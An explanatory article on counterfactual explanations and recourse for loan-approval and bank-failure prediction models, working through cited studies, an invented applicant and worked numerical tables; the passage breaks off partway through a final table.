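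For the invented applicant, income can take five values in steps of $1,000, savings can take four, and card use can take five in steps of five points, which makes 100 possible files. The best score among them is 0.9, so the lender refuses all 100. If card use can also fall to 55%, there are 120 files and the lender approves two. Both have savings of $5,000 and card use of 55%, and one has an income of $43,000 and the other $44,000.

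The list of combinations an applicant could reach grows quickly, since ten features with five values each can give nearly ten million. Kothari and colleagues therefore divide the features into groups, so that changes in one group don't restrict changes in another, and list the possibilities for each group separately. These lists depend only on the applicants and the limits on what they can change, so a lender can reuse them for every model it considers.

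One can also check for recourse without running the model. Suppose the applicant could reach the files of 3% of the good payers in a dataset. A model that wrongly refuses fewer than 3% of the good payers in that dataset must approve at least one of those files, so the applicant has recourse.

An accurate model can still give people predictions they cannot change. In an invented example from Kothari and colleagues, a model knows only whether a person has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Of 42 people who fit both descriptions, 27 failed to repay and 15 repaid. In the other three groups most people repaid, so the most accurate model refuses only these 42. None of them can get younger or undo an earlier application, so none of them, including the 15 who repaid, can change the refusal.

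The researchers then audited logistic regression, gradient boosting, and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on three public datasets. They used only limits that should apply to everyone. The table gives the share of refused people with no recourse.

| Data | People | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans (FICO) | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
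| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the home-equity data, the random forest and gradient boosting ranked borrowers almost equally well, so a lender could choose gradient boosting to leave fewer borrowers without recourse. On Give Me Some Credit, the random forest left almost nobody without recourse, but it ranked borrowers clearly worse (0.79 against 0.84).

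Kothari and colleagues also tested DiCE, the program from the previous section that returns several counterfactuals at once. Among applicants refused by gradient boosting on the home-equity data, it gave 42.1% advice that broke one of the limits. It found nothing for another 42.7%, although about half of them did have recourse. When DiCE finds nothing, a user can't tell whether no allowed change would reverse the refusal or the search missed one.

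A refusal that an applicant can't change can last, because a lender learns whether people repay only from those it approves. A creditworthy person whom the model always refuses never gets the chance to prove it wrong. Still, a model without immutable features isn't always better, since Ustun and colleagues accept that these features can make a model more accurate and harder to manipulate.

### Reasons that can't help

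Many American lenders use SHAP or a similar method to choose the reasons in a refusal notice. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether changing the listed features could reverse the decision. They define a feature's responsiveness score as the share of allowed changes to that feature alone that lead to approval.

In one example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. The model would approve the person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

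If the invented applicant could pay off the whole card in steps of five points, nine of the 16 possible changes would bring card use to 40% or lower and lead to approval, for a score of 0.56. If card use could fall only to 30%, three of ten changes would work and the score would be 0.3. With the limits from the table above, every feature scores 0, even when card use can fall to 55%, because no single change is enough. A score of 0 for every feature can mean that the prediction cannot change or that several features must change at once.

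Cheon and colleagues used the same three datasets. In the home-equity data, logistic regression refused 56.1% of people. Of these, 41.0% could have won approval by changing one feature, 36.8% only by changing two or more, and 22.2% could not have won it through any change open to them. The researchers then listed the four features with the highest SHAP scores for each refused person. In 77.3% of cases, changing just one of those features could not have reversed the decision, whichever one it was. With LIME, the figure was 92.7%.

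Removing features that nobody can change helped only a little, and 70.3% of the SHAP lists still contained nothing useful. That share was 46.8% on Give Me Some Credit and 100% on the German data.

The share of fixed predictions depends on the particular trained model as well as on the data, so a lender would have to audit the model it uses. For logistic regression on the home-equity data, the share is 22.2% in both studies. For gradient boosting, Cheon and colleagues report 53.1%, more than twice the figure from Kothari and colleagues.

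Naming a feature that can reverse the decision may still not be enough. In a further test, Cheon and colleagues kept the exact figures in Give Me Some Credit instead of grouping them into ranges. This made it impossible to list every reachable file, so they sampled 500 allowed changes per feature. If none of the 500 reverses the decision, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of the allowed changes to that feature would.

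One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The gradient boosting model would have approved them at 66%, or anywhere below 50.4%, but not at 55%. Another applicant had a monthly income of $4,100, and the only change in income that would have led to approval was a decrease of at least $581. A notice that gave "income" as the reason for refusal would have misled this applicant into trying to earn more.

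When Cheon and colleagues chose the reasons by responsiveness, every feature they listed could reverse the decision, as the definition guarantees. But only 41.0% of the people refused on the home-equity data got any reasons. When nothing an applicant can do would change the prediction, the researchers propose withholding the explanation and alerting the developers or a regulator. This would avoid giving false hope, but a reason that can't help someone win approval can still reveal an error in their file or a discriminatory model. A lender could preserve that information by giving applicants the reasons and telling them that nothing they can do would reverse the decision.

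### Keeping advice close to real cases

An action set removes changes that a person can't make, but it doesn't remove results that are possible but strange, such as the first section's applicant with no income and $34,000 in savings. One way to discourage these results is to add a penalty to the integer program, as the 2020 method DACE does. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (Nguyen Thanh, Giang Thi Thu and colleagues, 2025) speeds up DACE and applies it to credit approval.

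The local outlier factor compares how isolated a file is with how isolated its neighbours are. A value near 1 means the file is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a value well above 1 marks an outlier. In the simplest version, which the program uses, a file 3 units from the nearest real record scores 3 if that record is 1 unit from its own nearest neighbour. The program looks for the file that minimises the distance from the applicant's file plus λ times this score.

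The penalty can make the advice more demanding. Without the limits on the invented applicant, the nearest approved file has card use of 40%, at a distance of 1.6 deviations. Another approved file has income of $44,000, savings of $6,000 and card use of 60%, at a distance of 2.47. Suppose the first file has an outlier score of 2 and the second a score of 1. With λ = 1 the totals are 3.6 and 3.47, so the program chooses the second file, which requires 0.87 deviations more change. With λ = 0.5 it chooses the first.

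Nguyen Thanh and colleagues didn't run their program without the penalty, so their results don't show how much more real applicants had to change because of it. DACE finds the record nearest to the altered file by comparing every record with every other, which takes 400 constraints for 20 records and 40,000 for 200. Nguyen Thanh's version adds one variable for the smallest distance and needs only two constraints per record, or 40 and 400. The researchers timed both versions on ten refused applicants per model, with 20 records for comparison and at most four changed features.

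| Data | Model | DACE (seconds) | New version (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Logistic regression | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| German credit | Random forest | 59.7 | 35.8 |
| Home-equity loans | Logistic regression | 28.5 | 16.6 |
| Home-equity loans | Random forest | 1,114.9 | 242.8 |

The quality of the counterfactuals stayed the same. The researchers calculated outlier scores afterwards, using ten neighbours instead of one, and the averages were between 0.97 and 1.12. Even so, the random forest on the home-equity data took about four minutes per person, and 20 records only roughly represent real borrowers.

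An applicant may be unable to make the changes that a plausible counterfactual requires. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) presents a method designed mainly to give advice that still holds when the model changes (see "When the lender retrains its model"). The method can choose its counterfactuals from the records of real borrowers, which makes them plausible by design, but a real borrower may be older or younger than the applicant. In one example from the German data, the method first suggested changing the applicant's age. After the researchers held such features constant and penalised long lists of changes, it suggested a smaller loan over a shorter period.

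### Who sets the limits

Turbal and colleagues present the smaller loan as a change the applicant can make, and Ustun and colleagues also treat loan amount and length as changeable in the German data. Kothari and colleagues treat both as fixed. Either choice is defensible, because anyone can ask for a smaller loan, but half the amount is not enough for someone who needs all of it to buy a car.

Limits that are too loose make recourse look more common than it is. Kothari and colleagues reran Ustun and colleagues' program on the home-equity refusals with three sets of limits. When the limits only fixed some features, set ranges and required whole-number steps, the program found an action for 99.9% of refused people, but for 95.5% of them the action broke one of the full set of limits. When the researchers also limited the direction in which each feature could move, the program found an action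 for 85.9%, and 41.1% still got an action that broke a limit. The remaining errors came from rules that link several features, which this version of the program couldn't apply. With the full set of limits, 77.8% had recourse.

Limits that are too tight make the search wrongly report that an applicant can do nothing. For the invented applicant, the difference between 55% and 60% card use is $500, and it decides whether the lender reports that nothing can be done. Published limits can be questionable too. In the list that Kothari and colleagues give for Give Me Some Credit, a debt ratio can rise to 1 or more but can never fall back below 1. If the audit applied this limit as printed, some of the 15.6% it found to be without recourse may actually have had it.

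Kothari and colleagues recommend starting an audit with the limits that nobody disputes, which a modeller can take from the definitions of the features. When the parties disagree about other limits, they suggest leaving those out. If a person has no recourse under the undisputed limits, adding stricter ones can't change the result, so the disagreement doesn't matter for that person. If the person does have recourse, the audit has proved little, because real people face more limits than these.

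Other methods take these limits from experts, data or the person seeking advice. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines strict rules written by experts with softer ones that a program infers from statistical patterns. These patterns show which features tended to occur together in past cases, which is weak evidence of what one person can do next. *RealAC* (Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) lets people freeze any feature they can't or don't want to change. In the experiments, the researchers froze features at random, so the results don't show what real users would freeze or whether useful advice would remain.

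### Unequal effort

Once a lender can measure the cost of recourse, it can compare that cost between groups. Ustun and colleagues did this for men and women in the German data, with a model that didn't use sex as a feature. They found that the cost could still differ between men and women with the same repayment outcome and a similar predicted risk. They show the difference in charts without a summary figure, and the dataset has only 1,000 people, so the result illustrates that a gap can occur more than it measures the gap's size.

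In one matched pair, the woman and the man each had an option that changed the same three features: the loan amount, its length and having a telephone. The woman would have had to cut her loan by 88%, from $7,432 to $912, and repay it in 7 months instead of 36. The man would have had to cut his by 77%, from $15,857 to $3,684, and repay it in 21 months instead of 36.

Two groups can have the same approval rate while refused applicants in one need another $200 of income to be approved and those in the other need $400. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* calls this gap masked inequality, because the usual fairness tests compare only decisions or error rates. The gap may also widen over time, since a refusal can deprive people of money they need to improve their finances.

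To reduce the gap, a lender would normally have to search for the smallest change that would get each refused applicant approved, and repeat the search each time training updated the weights. The paper replaces the search with a formula. For a weighted sum, the shortest straight-line distance to approval is the missing score divided by a number that depends only on the weights and the scale. The invented applicant is 1.2 points short, and one deviation of income, savings or card use is worth 0.6, 0.3 or 0.75 points, so the distance is 1.2 / √(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.75²), or about 1.19 deviations.

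*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* tests two penalties on unequal effort, using mortgage data. The first treats each feature as independent, and it cut the effort gap between men and women by more than half. The second also counts the effects of one feature on another. It cut the gap by more than 90%, but it harmed the predictions more and raised the lender's expected losses. The risk-adjusted return on capital fell with both penalties but stayed positive. Narrowing the gap often improved results on the usual fairness tests as well.

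Average effort can mislead when some people have no recourse. Under the first set of limits, the invented applicant can't reach approval, yet the formula still gives 1.19. Leaving such people out would also mislead, because a group in which many refusals are final could then appear to need less effort than a group in which everyone has a difficult but possible route. A lender comparing groups should therefore report the share of people without recourse alongside the average effort of the rest.

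## Banks and companies predicted to fail

Researchers have also applied counterfactual explanations to models that predict bank failure, which forecast an event rather than decide whether to approve a loan. Gunonu, Altun and Cavus believe their 2024 preprint, *Explainable bank failure prediction models*, is the first to use these explanations to work out what a bank could do to avoid failing. *Computational Economics* published a version of the preprint in 2026.

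### Forecasting American bank failures

Gunonu and colleagues took their data from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits at American banks. They collected 445,493 observations of active banks and 39,835 of closed ones, and used data from 2008 to 2023. They trained their models on 80% of the cases from 2008–2014, then tested them on the other 20% and on cases from 2014–2023. For the closed banks they applied a one-year lag, so that the models had to predict failures in advance.

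They tried three groups of ratios, and the best group contained five:

- **Risk-based capital divided by size.** Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The risk-based ratio compares it with the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily. The researchers then divide this ratio by the bank's total assets.
- **Net interest margin.** This is the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, as a percentage of the assets that earn interest.
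- **Cost of funding.** This is the interest it pays, as a percentage of the same assets.
- **Leverage ratio.** This is Tier 1 capital as a percentage of total assets, with no adjustment for risk.
- **Return on equity.** This is the year's profit as a percentage of shareholders' money.

Failures are rare, so a forecasting model is easy to overrate. If seven banks in 930 fail, a program that never predicts a failure is right 99.2% of the time. To avoid this problem, Gogas, Papadimitriou and Agrapetidou (2018), in *Forecasting bank failures and stress testing*, built a sample of 1,443 banks, made up of all 481 American banks that failed in 2007–2013 and two survivors for each.

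Gunonu and colleagues compared several remedies. Undersampling discards healthy banks, oversampling repeats failed ones, and SMOTE creates artificial failed banks by combining the figures of real ones. Cost-sensitive training leaves the data unchanged but penalises the model more heavily for errors on failed banks. They judged the results by accuracy and by the F1 score, which is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + mistakes), where hits are failures the model predicted and mistakes are failures it missed plus false alarms.

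The table shows how a single decision tree performed on data from 2014–2023, using four ratios from Gogas and colleagues. The preprint gives only accuracy and F1. The last two columns are the whole numbers that fit those figures if the test set had about 930 banks.

| Training | Accuracy | F1 | Hits | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data left alone | 99.36% | 0.40 | 2 | 6 |
| Undersampling | 96.89% | 0.33 | 7 | 29 |
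| Oversampling | 97.00% | 0.33 | 7 | 28 |
| SMOTE | 95.92% | 0.27 | 7 | 38 |
| Cost-sensitive | 99.57% | 0.75 | 6 | 4 |

The tree trained on unaltered data was right more than 99% of the time but missed most of the failures. Three of the remedies found all or nearly all of them but raised dozens of false alarms. Cost-sensitive training did best.

The researchers based their explanations on a random forest with cost-sensitive training and the five ratios listed above. Its accuracy in the later period was 99.89% and its F1 score was 0.923, which corresponds to six correctly predicted failures and one error. One more missed failure would have cut the F1 score to 0.83, so the result is encouraging but rests on very few failures. By the same arithmetic, about one bank in ten failed in the test data from 2008–2014, and fewer than one in a hundred in the data from 2014–2023.

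### Three ways to find a safe bank

Gunonu and colleagues compared three methods that Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues had gathered into one software package in *counterfactuals* (2023). The What-If method searches the real cases for which the model gives the wanted prediction and returns the one closest to the case in question. It measures closeness by dividing each feature's change by that feature's range in the data and averaging the results.

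*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) introduces the nearest-instance method. This method also starts from the closest real case that has the desired outcome and that the model classified correctly. It then copies values from that case into the original file one at a time, choosing the value that helps most at each step, and stops as soon as the prediction changes.

Suppose the invented applicant's nearest approved neighbour earns $52,000, has $5,000 in savings and uses 55% of the card limit, for a score of 1.45. What-If would return the neighbour's whole file, which changes all three features. The nearest-instance method first tries each value separately. The neighbour's income would raise the applicant's score from −0.2 to 0.4, the savings to 0.1 and the card use to 0.55, so the method copies the card use. It then tries adding each of the other two values. Adding the income raises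 the score to 1.15, which is enough, so the method stops with two changes.

"Helps most" can mean the largest gain in score per feature changed, per unit of distance, or per unit of lost plausibility. Whichever the user picks, the method always returns an answer, because in the worst case it copies the whole neighbour. Brughmans and colleagues wanted this guarantee because American law requires reasons for every refusal. But people who have no recourse also get an answer, with no sign that they can't make the changes it describes.

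The multi-objective search is a genetic algorithm that scores every candidate separately on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. Like *P$^2$CE*, it returns every candidate that no other beats on one quality without doing worse on another, so the user doesn't have to decide how much each quality matters. Dandl and colleagues tested it on a German loan customer whom a model gave a 38.2% chance of being a good risk. They asked for at least 60% and ruled out changes to age and length of employment. The search returned 82 candidates, but only 40 reached 60%, so the results need checking before they are given to a customer.

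Gunonu and colleagues tested all three methods with every combination of model and balancing technique. The nearest-instance method usually produced the counterfactuals closest to the original bank. Both it and the multi-objective search changed fewer ratios than What-If, because What-If returns another bank's complete figures. The researchers recommend the nearest-instance method with cost-sensitive training, although they found that explanations were most consistent when the data were unbalanced.

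The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers present the results as charts of averages, without a table. Their results section describes What-If as the worst of the three on sparsity, but their conclusion names it among the two best. Validity should measure whether the model now predicts that the changed bank will survive, but their formula checks whether the changed bank is close to the original, which is proximity. They also report that What-If's validity varied widely, even though that method picks only from banks that the model already rates as safe. The validity figures may therefore have measured something other than whether the prediction changed.

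### Bank A

To show how a bank might use the explanations, Gunonu and colleagues randomly picked two banks that the model predicted would fail. The nearest-instance method gave one counterfactual for the first, Bank A. The first row is in millionths and the others are percentages.

| Ratio | Bank A | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based capital ratio ÷ total assets | 2.88 | 209.77 |
| Net interest margin | 3.27 | 0.89 |
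| Cost of funding | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Leverage ratio | 7.63 | 8.05 |
| Return on equity | −20.47 | 1.72 |

The bank would have to go from a heavy loss to a small profit while giving up almost three quarters of its interest margin. For every $100 of assets, Bank A has about $7.63 of capital and loses 20.47% of it in a year, or $1.56. In the counterfactual it has $8.05 and earns 1.72%, or $0.14. Its annual result has to improve by $1.70, but the lower margin takes away another $2.38. The bank would need roughly $4 more from lower loan losses, lower running costs or higher fees. (The sum treats all assets as earning interest and Tier 1 capital as all of the shareholders' money, so it is approximate.)

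Some healthy banks have figures like these. A bank that holds mostly government bonds earns little interest, but it loses little on bad loans, and its risk-based capital ratio is high because the bonds have low risk weights. Bank A could move in that direction by selling loans and buying bonds. However, a bank losing this much money probably has bad loans, and selling them for less than their book value would immediately reduce its capital, while the counterfactual requires its leverage ratio to rise.

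The change in the first row is even harder, and no manager could make it. The value has to increase 73-fold, so Bank A would need a risk-based capital ratio 73 times as high, one seventy-third of its assets, or some combination of the two. Capital per dollar of assets rises by only about 5%, so most of the change would have to come from shrinking. If both banks had a risk-based ratio of 10%, Bank A would have about $3.5 billion in assets and the bank in the counterfactual about $48 million. The method copies its values from a real bank, and that bank was probably much smaller.

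The program treated the two banks as close neighbours because of how it scaled differences. Return on equity in these data runs from −12,000% to 1,000%, presumably because a few banks had almost no equity. Dividing by that range makes Bank A's swing from a 20% loss to a profit count only as much as a 0.05-point change in the interest margin, and the 73-fold change counts for even less. The margin makes up about 94% of the total distance, so changes in the other features add little. Dividing by the median absolute deviation instead would have reduced this distortion.

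Gunonu and colleagues conclude from the single answer that there is only one way to reverse the forecast for Bank A. The method can't show that, because it copied values from one neighbour until the model's prediction changed and checked no other combination. Limits like those described in the previous section would at least have ruled out the most unrealistic changes. The package by Dandl and colleagues let users set such limits for the multi-objective search, but not yet for the nearest-instance method.

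### Bank B

For Bank B the method returned three counterfactuals. The first row is again in millionths.

| Ratio | Bank B | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based capital ratio ÷ total assets | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 23.15 |
| Net interest margin | 3.15 | 3.15 | 2.77 | 3.15 |
| Cost of funding | 2.47 | 2.07 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Leverage ratio | 11.37 | 11.66 | 11.66 | 11.66 |
| Return on equity | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.63 |

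The preprint is inconsistent about the third. Its text says that the capital measure should decrease, and the table marks it with a downward arrow, but the printed value is six times as high as Bank B's. Bank B's value is 3.838692e-06 and the new one is 2.314775e-05, where the last two digits give the number of places to move the decimal point left. The table alone doesn't show whether the 05 is a misprint for 06. If it is, the value falls by 40% and the arrow is right. If the 05 is correct, someone may have compared 3.8 with 2.3 and overlooked the exponents. The two readings give a bank opposite advice. It would need a lower capital ratio or a bigger bank if the 05 is a misprint, and a higher ratio or a much smaller bank if it is correct.

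Gunonu and colleagues present the three counterfactuals as alternatives a bank can choose from. But all three contain the same new leverage ratio, which suggests that they come from one neighbour. The original nearest-instance method returns a single answer, but Dandl and colleagues added an option that returns every combination that works. With that option, the program would have copied the leverage ratio first and, when that wasn't enough, found three ways to complete the change.

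Bank B is also an odd candidate for failure. It is profitable, and its leverage ratio is more than twice the 5% that American rules require, among other tests, for a bank to count as well capitalised. The preprint doesn't say whether it failed. If the bank survived, the forecast was a false alarm, but the counterfactuals still show that the forecast depended on 0.29 points of leverage and one other small change. A supervisor could reasonably treat such a bank as borderline and examine it before acting on the forecast.

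### Ratios that share their parts

A firm can rarely change one ratio and leave the others alone, because ratios share numerators and denominators, whereas a loan applicant can usually pay down a credit card without changing their salary. The first section mentioned a firm that a model would not have flagged if its debts had been 60% of its assets instead of 75%. Suppose that it has $100 million in assets, $75 million in debts and a profit of $2 million, and that it would keep earning 2% on whatever assets it has. It could reach 60% by selling either new shares or assets and using the money to repay debt.

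| | Now | Sell shares | Sell assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets ($ million) | 100 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Debts ($ million) | 75 | 60 | 37.5 |
| Shareholders' money ($ million) | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| Profit ($ million) | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Debts ÷ assets | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| Return on assets | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Return on equity | 8% | 5% | 5% |

Return on equity must fall to 5% on both routes, because return on assets always equals return on equity multiplied by the share of assets funded by shareholders. A counterfactual that lowers the debt ratio to 60% and leaves both returns unchanged describes accounts that no firm could have. If the model uses all three ratios, its forecast for such a firm means very little.

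Bank B shows a milder version of the problem. Its net interest margin is roughly the interest rate it earns minus the rate it pays, which implies that it earns about 5.6% interest on its assets. In the first counterfactual, the bank pays 0.4 points less for its funding but keeps the same margin, so it must also charge borrowers 0.4 points less. That is possible, but a reader who sees only "reduce the cost of funding" wouldn't guess it. In the second, the margin falls by 0.38 points but return on equity stays the same, so the bank would have to make up about $0.38 a year per $100 of assets from another source. That is almost three quarters of its profit, which is about $0.53 a year per $100 of assets.

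One remedy is to add rules like those in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*. Such rules come from database research, where people use them to detect records that contradict themselves. A rule might forbid any record in which the two returns and the debt ratio are inconsistent with each other.

Another remedy is to change the accounts themselves and recalculate every ratio. Teodorescu and Toader (2026), in *From Variable Importance to Economic Scenarios*, used 360,249 observations of Romanian companies and gave a gradient boosting model each firm's size and industry, the items in its accounts and 44 ratios. They counted a firm as failing when its equity went from positive to negative. Changing one variable had little effect on the predicted chance of failure, while coherent changes to the accounts, which move many ratios together, had much larger effects. This is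 probably because the variables carry overlapping information, so improving a firm's debt ratio has little effect on the forecast if a dozen related figures stay the same.

A sparse explanation for a firm often lists a few changes that can't occur without others. Selling $15 million of new shares and repaying debt, for example, is one action that alters several ratios. An explanation that describes actions could be both short and consistent.

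Cho and Shin (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Incorporated Counterfactual Example-Based Explanation for Bankruptcy Prediction Model*, built accounting knowledge into the search for counterfactuals. They trained a neural network to predict corporate bankruptcy and found counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm whose search criteria include the nature of each financial variable, proximity, sparsity, how typical the result is, and which features matter most to the model. They compared their method with LIME and with a counterfactual search that lacked the accounting knowledge, and ran a qualitative survey of people who work in finance and accounting about the quality of the explanations. Practitioners are well placed to spot advice that no company could follow, but their opinions don't show that following the rest would make a company safer.

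A year later, the same researchers published *Feature-Weighted Counterfactual-Based Explanation for Bankruptcy Prediction* (Cho and Shin, 2023), which again used a genetic algorithm but steered it towards the features that counted most in the prediction model. They report advantages over choosing the nearest real company with the opposite prediction, a method that resembles What-If, and over a simple search without weights. Mc Grath and colleagues had found that weights of this kind shorten explanations of credit decisions. But a feature that matters greatly to a model can still be hard for a company to change. A company in trouble, for example, would already have raised its profits if it knew how.

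### Changing the forecast and preventing the failure

When the invented applicant's score reaches 1, the lender approves the loan because it has decided to follow the score. A bank's predicted risk does not determine whether the bank fails, and the forecast can affect the outcome only through the people who read it. *Predicting bank distress in Europe* (2025), a staff paper of the European Banking Authority, names supervisors as the users, who could spot weak banks early and step in before they fail.

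Companies are a mixed case. Cho and Shin point out that financial institutions build bankruptcy forecasts into their credit ratings. A company may therefore get a loan, or a cheaper one, by improving its forecast without becoming any safer, whereas its lender wants the risk itself to fall.

Bank B could raise its leverage ratio from 11.37% to 11.66% by reducing its assets by about 2.5%, for example by selling some bonds and repaying a short-term loan. Together with one of the other changes, this would make the model predict survival, but it would probably not reduce the bank's real chance of failing by much.

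Financial ratios can be symptoms of a bank's problems. Bad loans reduce both profit and capital, so low profit and low capital go together with failure in the data. A model can predict well from such patterns without containing any information about what happens when a bank deliberately changes one of those ratios. Dandl and colleagues note that most counterfactual methods, including all three in their package, ignore cause and effect because researchers rarely know the causal structure (see "When the applicant acts on the advice").

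None of the five ratios measures interest rates, house prices or unemployment, which all affect how many banks fail. A funding cost of 2.65% is high when the central bank's rate is near zero, as it was in America for most of 2009–2015, and low when that rate is above 5%, as it was in late 2023. A model trained on data from 2008–2014 could associate high funding costs with failure partly because interest rates were higher at the start of the crisis. The counterfactual that lowers Bank B's cost of funding might then reflect a year with lower interest rates more than a better-run bank.

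A company can also get into trouble because of another company. Du, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Evidence Subgraphs for Financial Risk Detection*, explain models that use each company's own figures and a network of links between companies, such as investments and supply contracts. A counterfactual for such a model can remove a link instead of changing a ratio. For example, the model might not have flagged a company if it had not depended on a particular supplier. Du and colleagues argue that counterfactuals alone leave too much out, because if removing two links is enough to change the prediction, the explanation may omit another partner that also poses a risk. They therefore combine the counterfactual search with a search for a part of the network that is sufficient to produce the original prediction. Their method outperformed 13 others on three sets of bankruptcy data. An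 explanation based on links can be more truthful than a list of ratios but harder for managers to use, since they may be unable to replace a supplier.

### Comparing the advice with what companies did

In *A sparsity algorithm for finding optimal counterfactual explanations*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested counterfactuals for corporate credit ratings by checking whether they matched real improvements. These ratings grade how likely a company is to repay its debts. The algorithm looks for the few accounting features that a company would have to change to get a higher rating. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested it on artificial data, then applied it to the quarterly accounts of American companies.

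When a company's rating rose from one quarter to the next, the counterfactual had identified most of the features that changed. This is better evidence than a proximity or sparsity score, because it compares the explanation with events outside the model. Companies with higher ratings also needed larger changes to improve further.

The comparison covers companies whose ratings improved, but all companies' accounts change every quarter. If the same features changed just as often in companies whose ratings stayed the same, the overlap would be weak evidence of what led to the upgrades. A stricter test would compare companies that made the suggested changes with similar companies that didn't, and count the upgrades in each group. For bank failures, the same test would need far more than the six or seven failures in the later data of Gunonu and colleagues.

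## When the applicant acts on the advice

The methods so far compare the applicant's real file with an altered one that the model would approve. To get the loan, the applicant has to turn the real file into the altered one, and most actions change several numbers at once. A pay rise usually adds to savings as well as income, and paying off a card with savings lowers both the debt and the savings. The applicant can therefore end up with a different file from the one in the explanation.

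### One change moves another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a bank that adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and lends if the total reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is refused with a total of $200,000. A balance of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000 would reverse the decision if the other stayed the same. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance. The applicant therefore needs a raise of only $10,000, rather than the $25,000 in the counterfactual, because $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

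The counterfactual is still valid, because the model would approve a file with a salary of $100,000 and a balance of $25,000. But that file belongs to someone who got a $25,000 raise and saved none of it. An applicant who got the raise and kept saving as before would have a balance of $32,500 and a total of $262,500, far more than the bank requires. The counterfactual describes a file the model would approve, but the applicant needs to know which action leads to approval.

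Karimi and colleagues work out where an action leads with a structural causal model, a set of equations with one for each feature. Each equation calculates a feature from the features that cause it, plus a remainder for everything the model leaves out. In the bank example:

salary = U₁

balance = 0.3 × salary + U₂

The program first calculates the remainders from the applicant's real file, so U₂ is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000, or $2,500. It then replaces the equation for whatever the applicant changes, which here becomes salary = 85,000. It recalculates everything that depends on the salary but keeps the old remainder, which gives a balance of 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500, or $28,000. Keeping the remainder makes the forecast specific to this applicant, who saves a little more than the rule predicts.

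The search then looks for the smallest deliberate change instead of the nearest file, and doesn't count the changes that follow from it. The raise changes two features and leads to a more distant file than the $5,000 of extra savings, but the raise itself is about half as large when each change is divided by its feature's range. If the causal model is right, the best action never requires a larger deliberate change than acting out the nearest counterfactual, because the search also considers that option.

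Karimi and colleagues also prove that changing only the named features produces the file described in the explanation if, and in general only if, no other feature depends on them. Changes in dependent features help in the bank example, but they can also do harm. In another of their examples, farmers who move a rice paddy 100 metres uphill for a better yield also make it about 1°C colder, and the yield may not improve. A borrower who takes a better-paid job raises their income but resets their length of employment, which many lenders also consider.

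On the German credit data, the researchers modelled the causal links among four features: sex, age, loan amount and repayment period. The model refused a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months. In the nearest counterfactual he was 38, so he would have had to wait six years. Under the advice from the causal search, he would wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 refused people, the older approach of choosing the nearest counterfactual took 39% more effort on average with logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. The researchers estimated the causal equations by regression and used them to judge both kinds of advice, so these reductions in effort are real only if the equations are accurate.

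A causal model also allows finer limits on actions than the action sets described earlier. A person can't change their credit score directly, for instance, but it can change when their salary or savings do. The modeller can also choose whether an action replaces a variable's equation or adds to it. Someone who borrows from family to raise their balance will presumably go on saving part of their salary, so the model should keep the equation for the balance and add the loan to it.

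### Working with partial knowledge

Nobody has reliable equations for household finance. The 30% rule fails for an applicant whose rent rises with their salary, and two people with identical files may spend the same raise differently. Karimi and colleagues accept that the true causal model is rarely known, but they argue that every recommendation to act depends on causal assumptions. Even methods that ignore causes assume that the features don't affect one another, or that people can hold the other features constant without extra effort.

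According to the review *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Karimi and others later proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. They also developed a method that finds actions with a high probability of success using only the causal graph, a diagram that shows which features affect which but leaves out the equations.

The graph can come from experts or from data. Markou and colleagues combine strict expert rules with softer statistical ones, which they get from the PC algorithm. The algorithm starts with links between the features and removes a link if statistical tests find that the two features are unrelated once others are taken into account. It then tries to work out the direction of each remaining link, but often can't. For example, low savings and high card debt go together whether people borrow because they have no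 savings or have no savings because they are paying off debt, and the two explanations imply different advice.

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* instead assumes that every link between features is linear and has a fixed strength. This makes it easy to calculate how changing one feature affects the others, but the results are only as accurate as the assumed links.

### The invented applicant's money

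Some links are bookkeeping and need no statistics. When the invented applicant uses savings to pay down the card, each $1,000 adds 0.3 to the score through lower card use and subtracts 0.1 through lower savings, for a net gain of 0.2. Using all $2,000 of savings therefore raises the score only from −0.2 to 0.2.

If the applicant also finds m thousand dollars of new money and pays p thousand dollars off the card in total, then

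score = −0.2 + 0.1m + 0.2p

where p can be at most 2 + m. Paying $4,000 of new money gives −0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.0, which is approval.

| Action | New money | Savings afterwards | Card use afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move all savings to the card | $0 | $0 | 60% | 0.2 |
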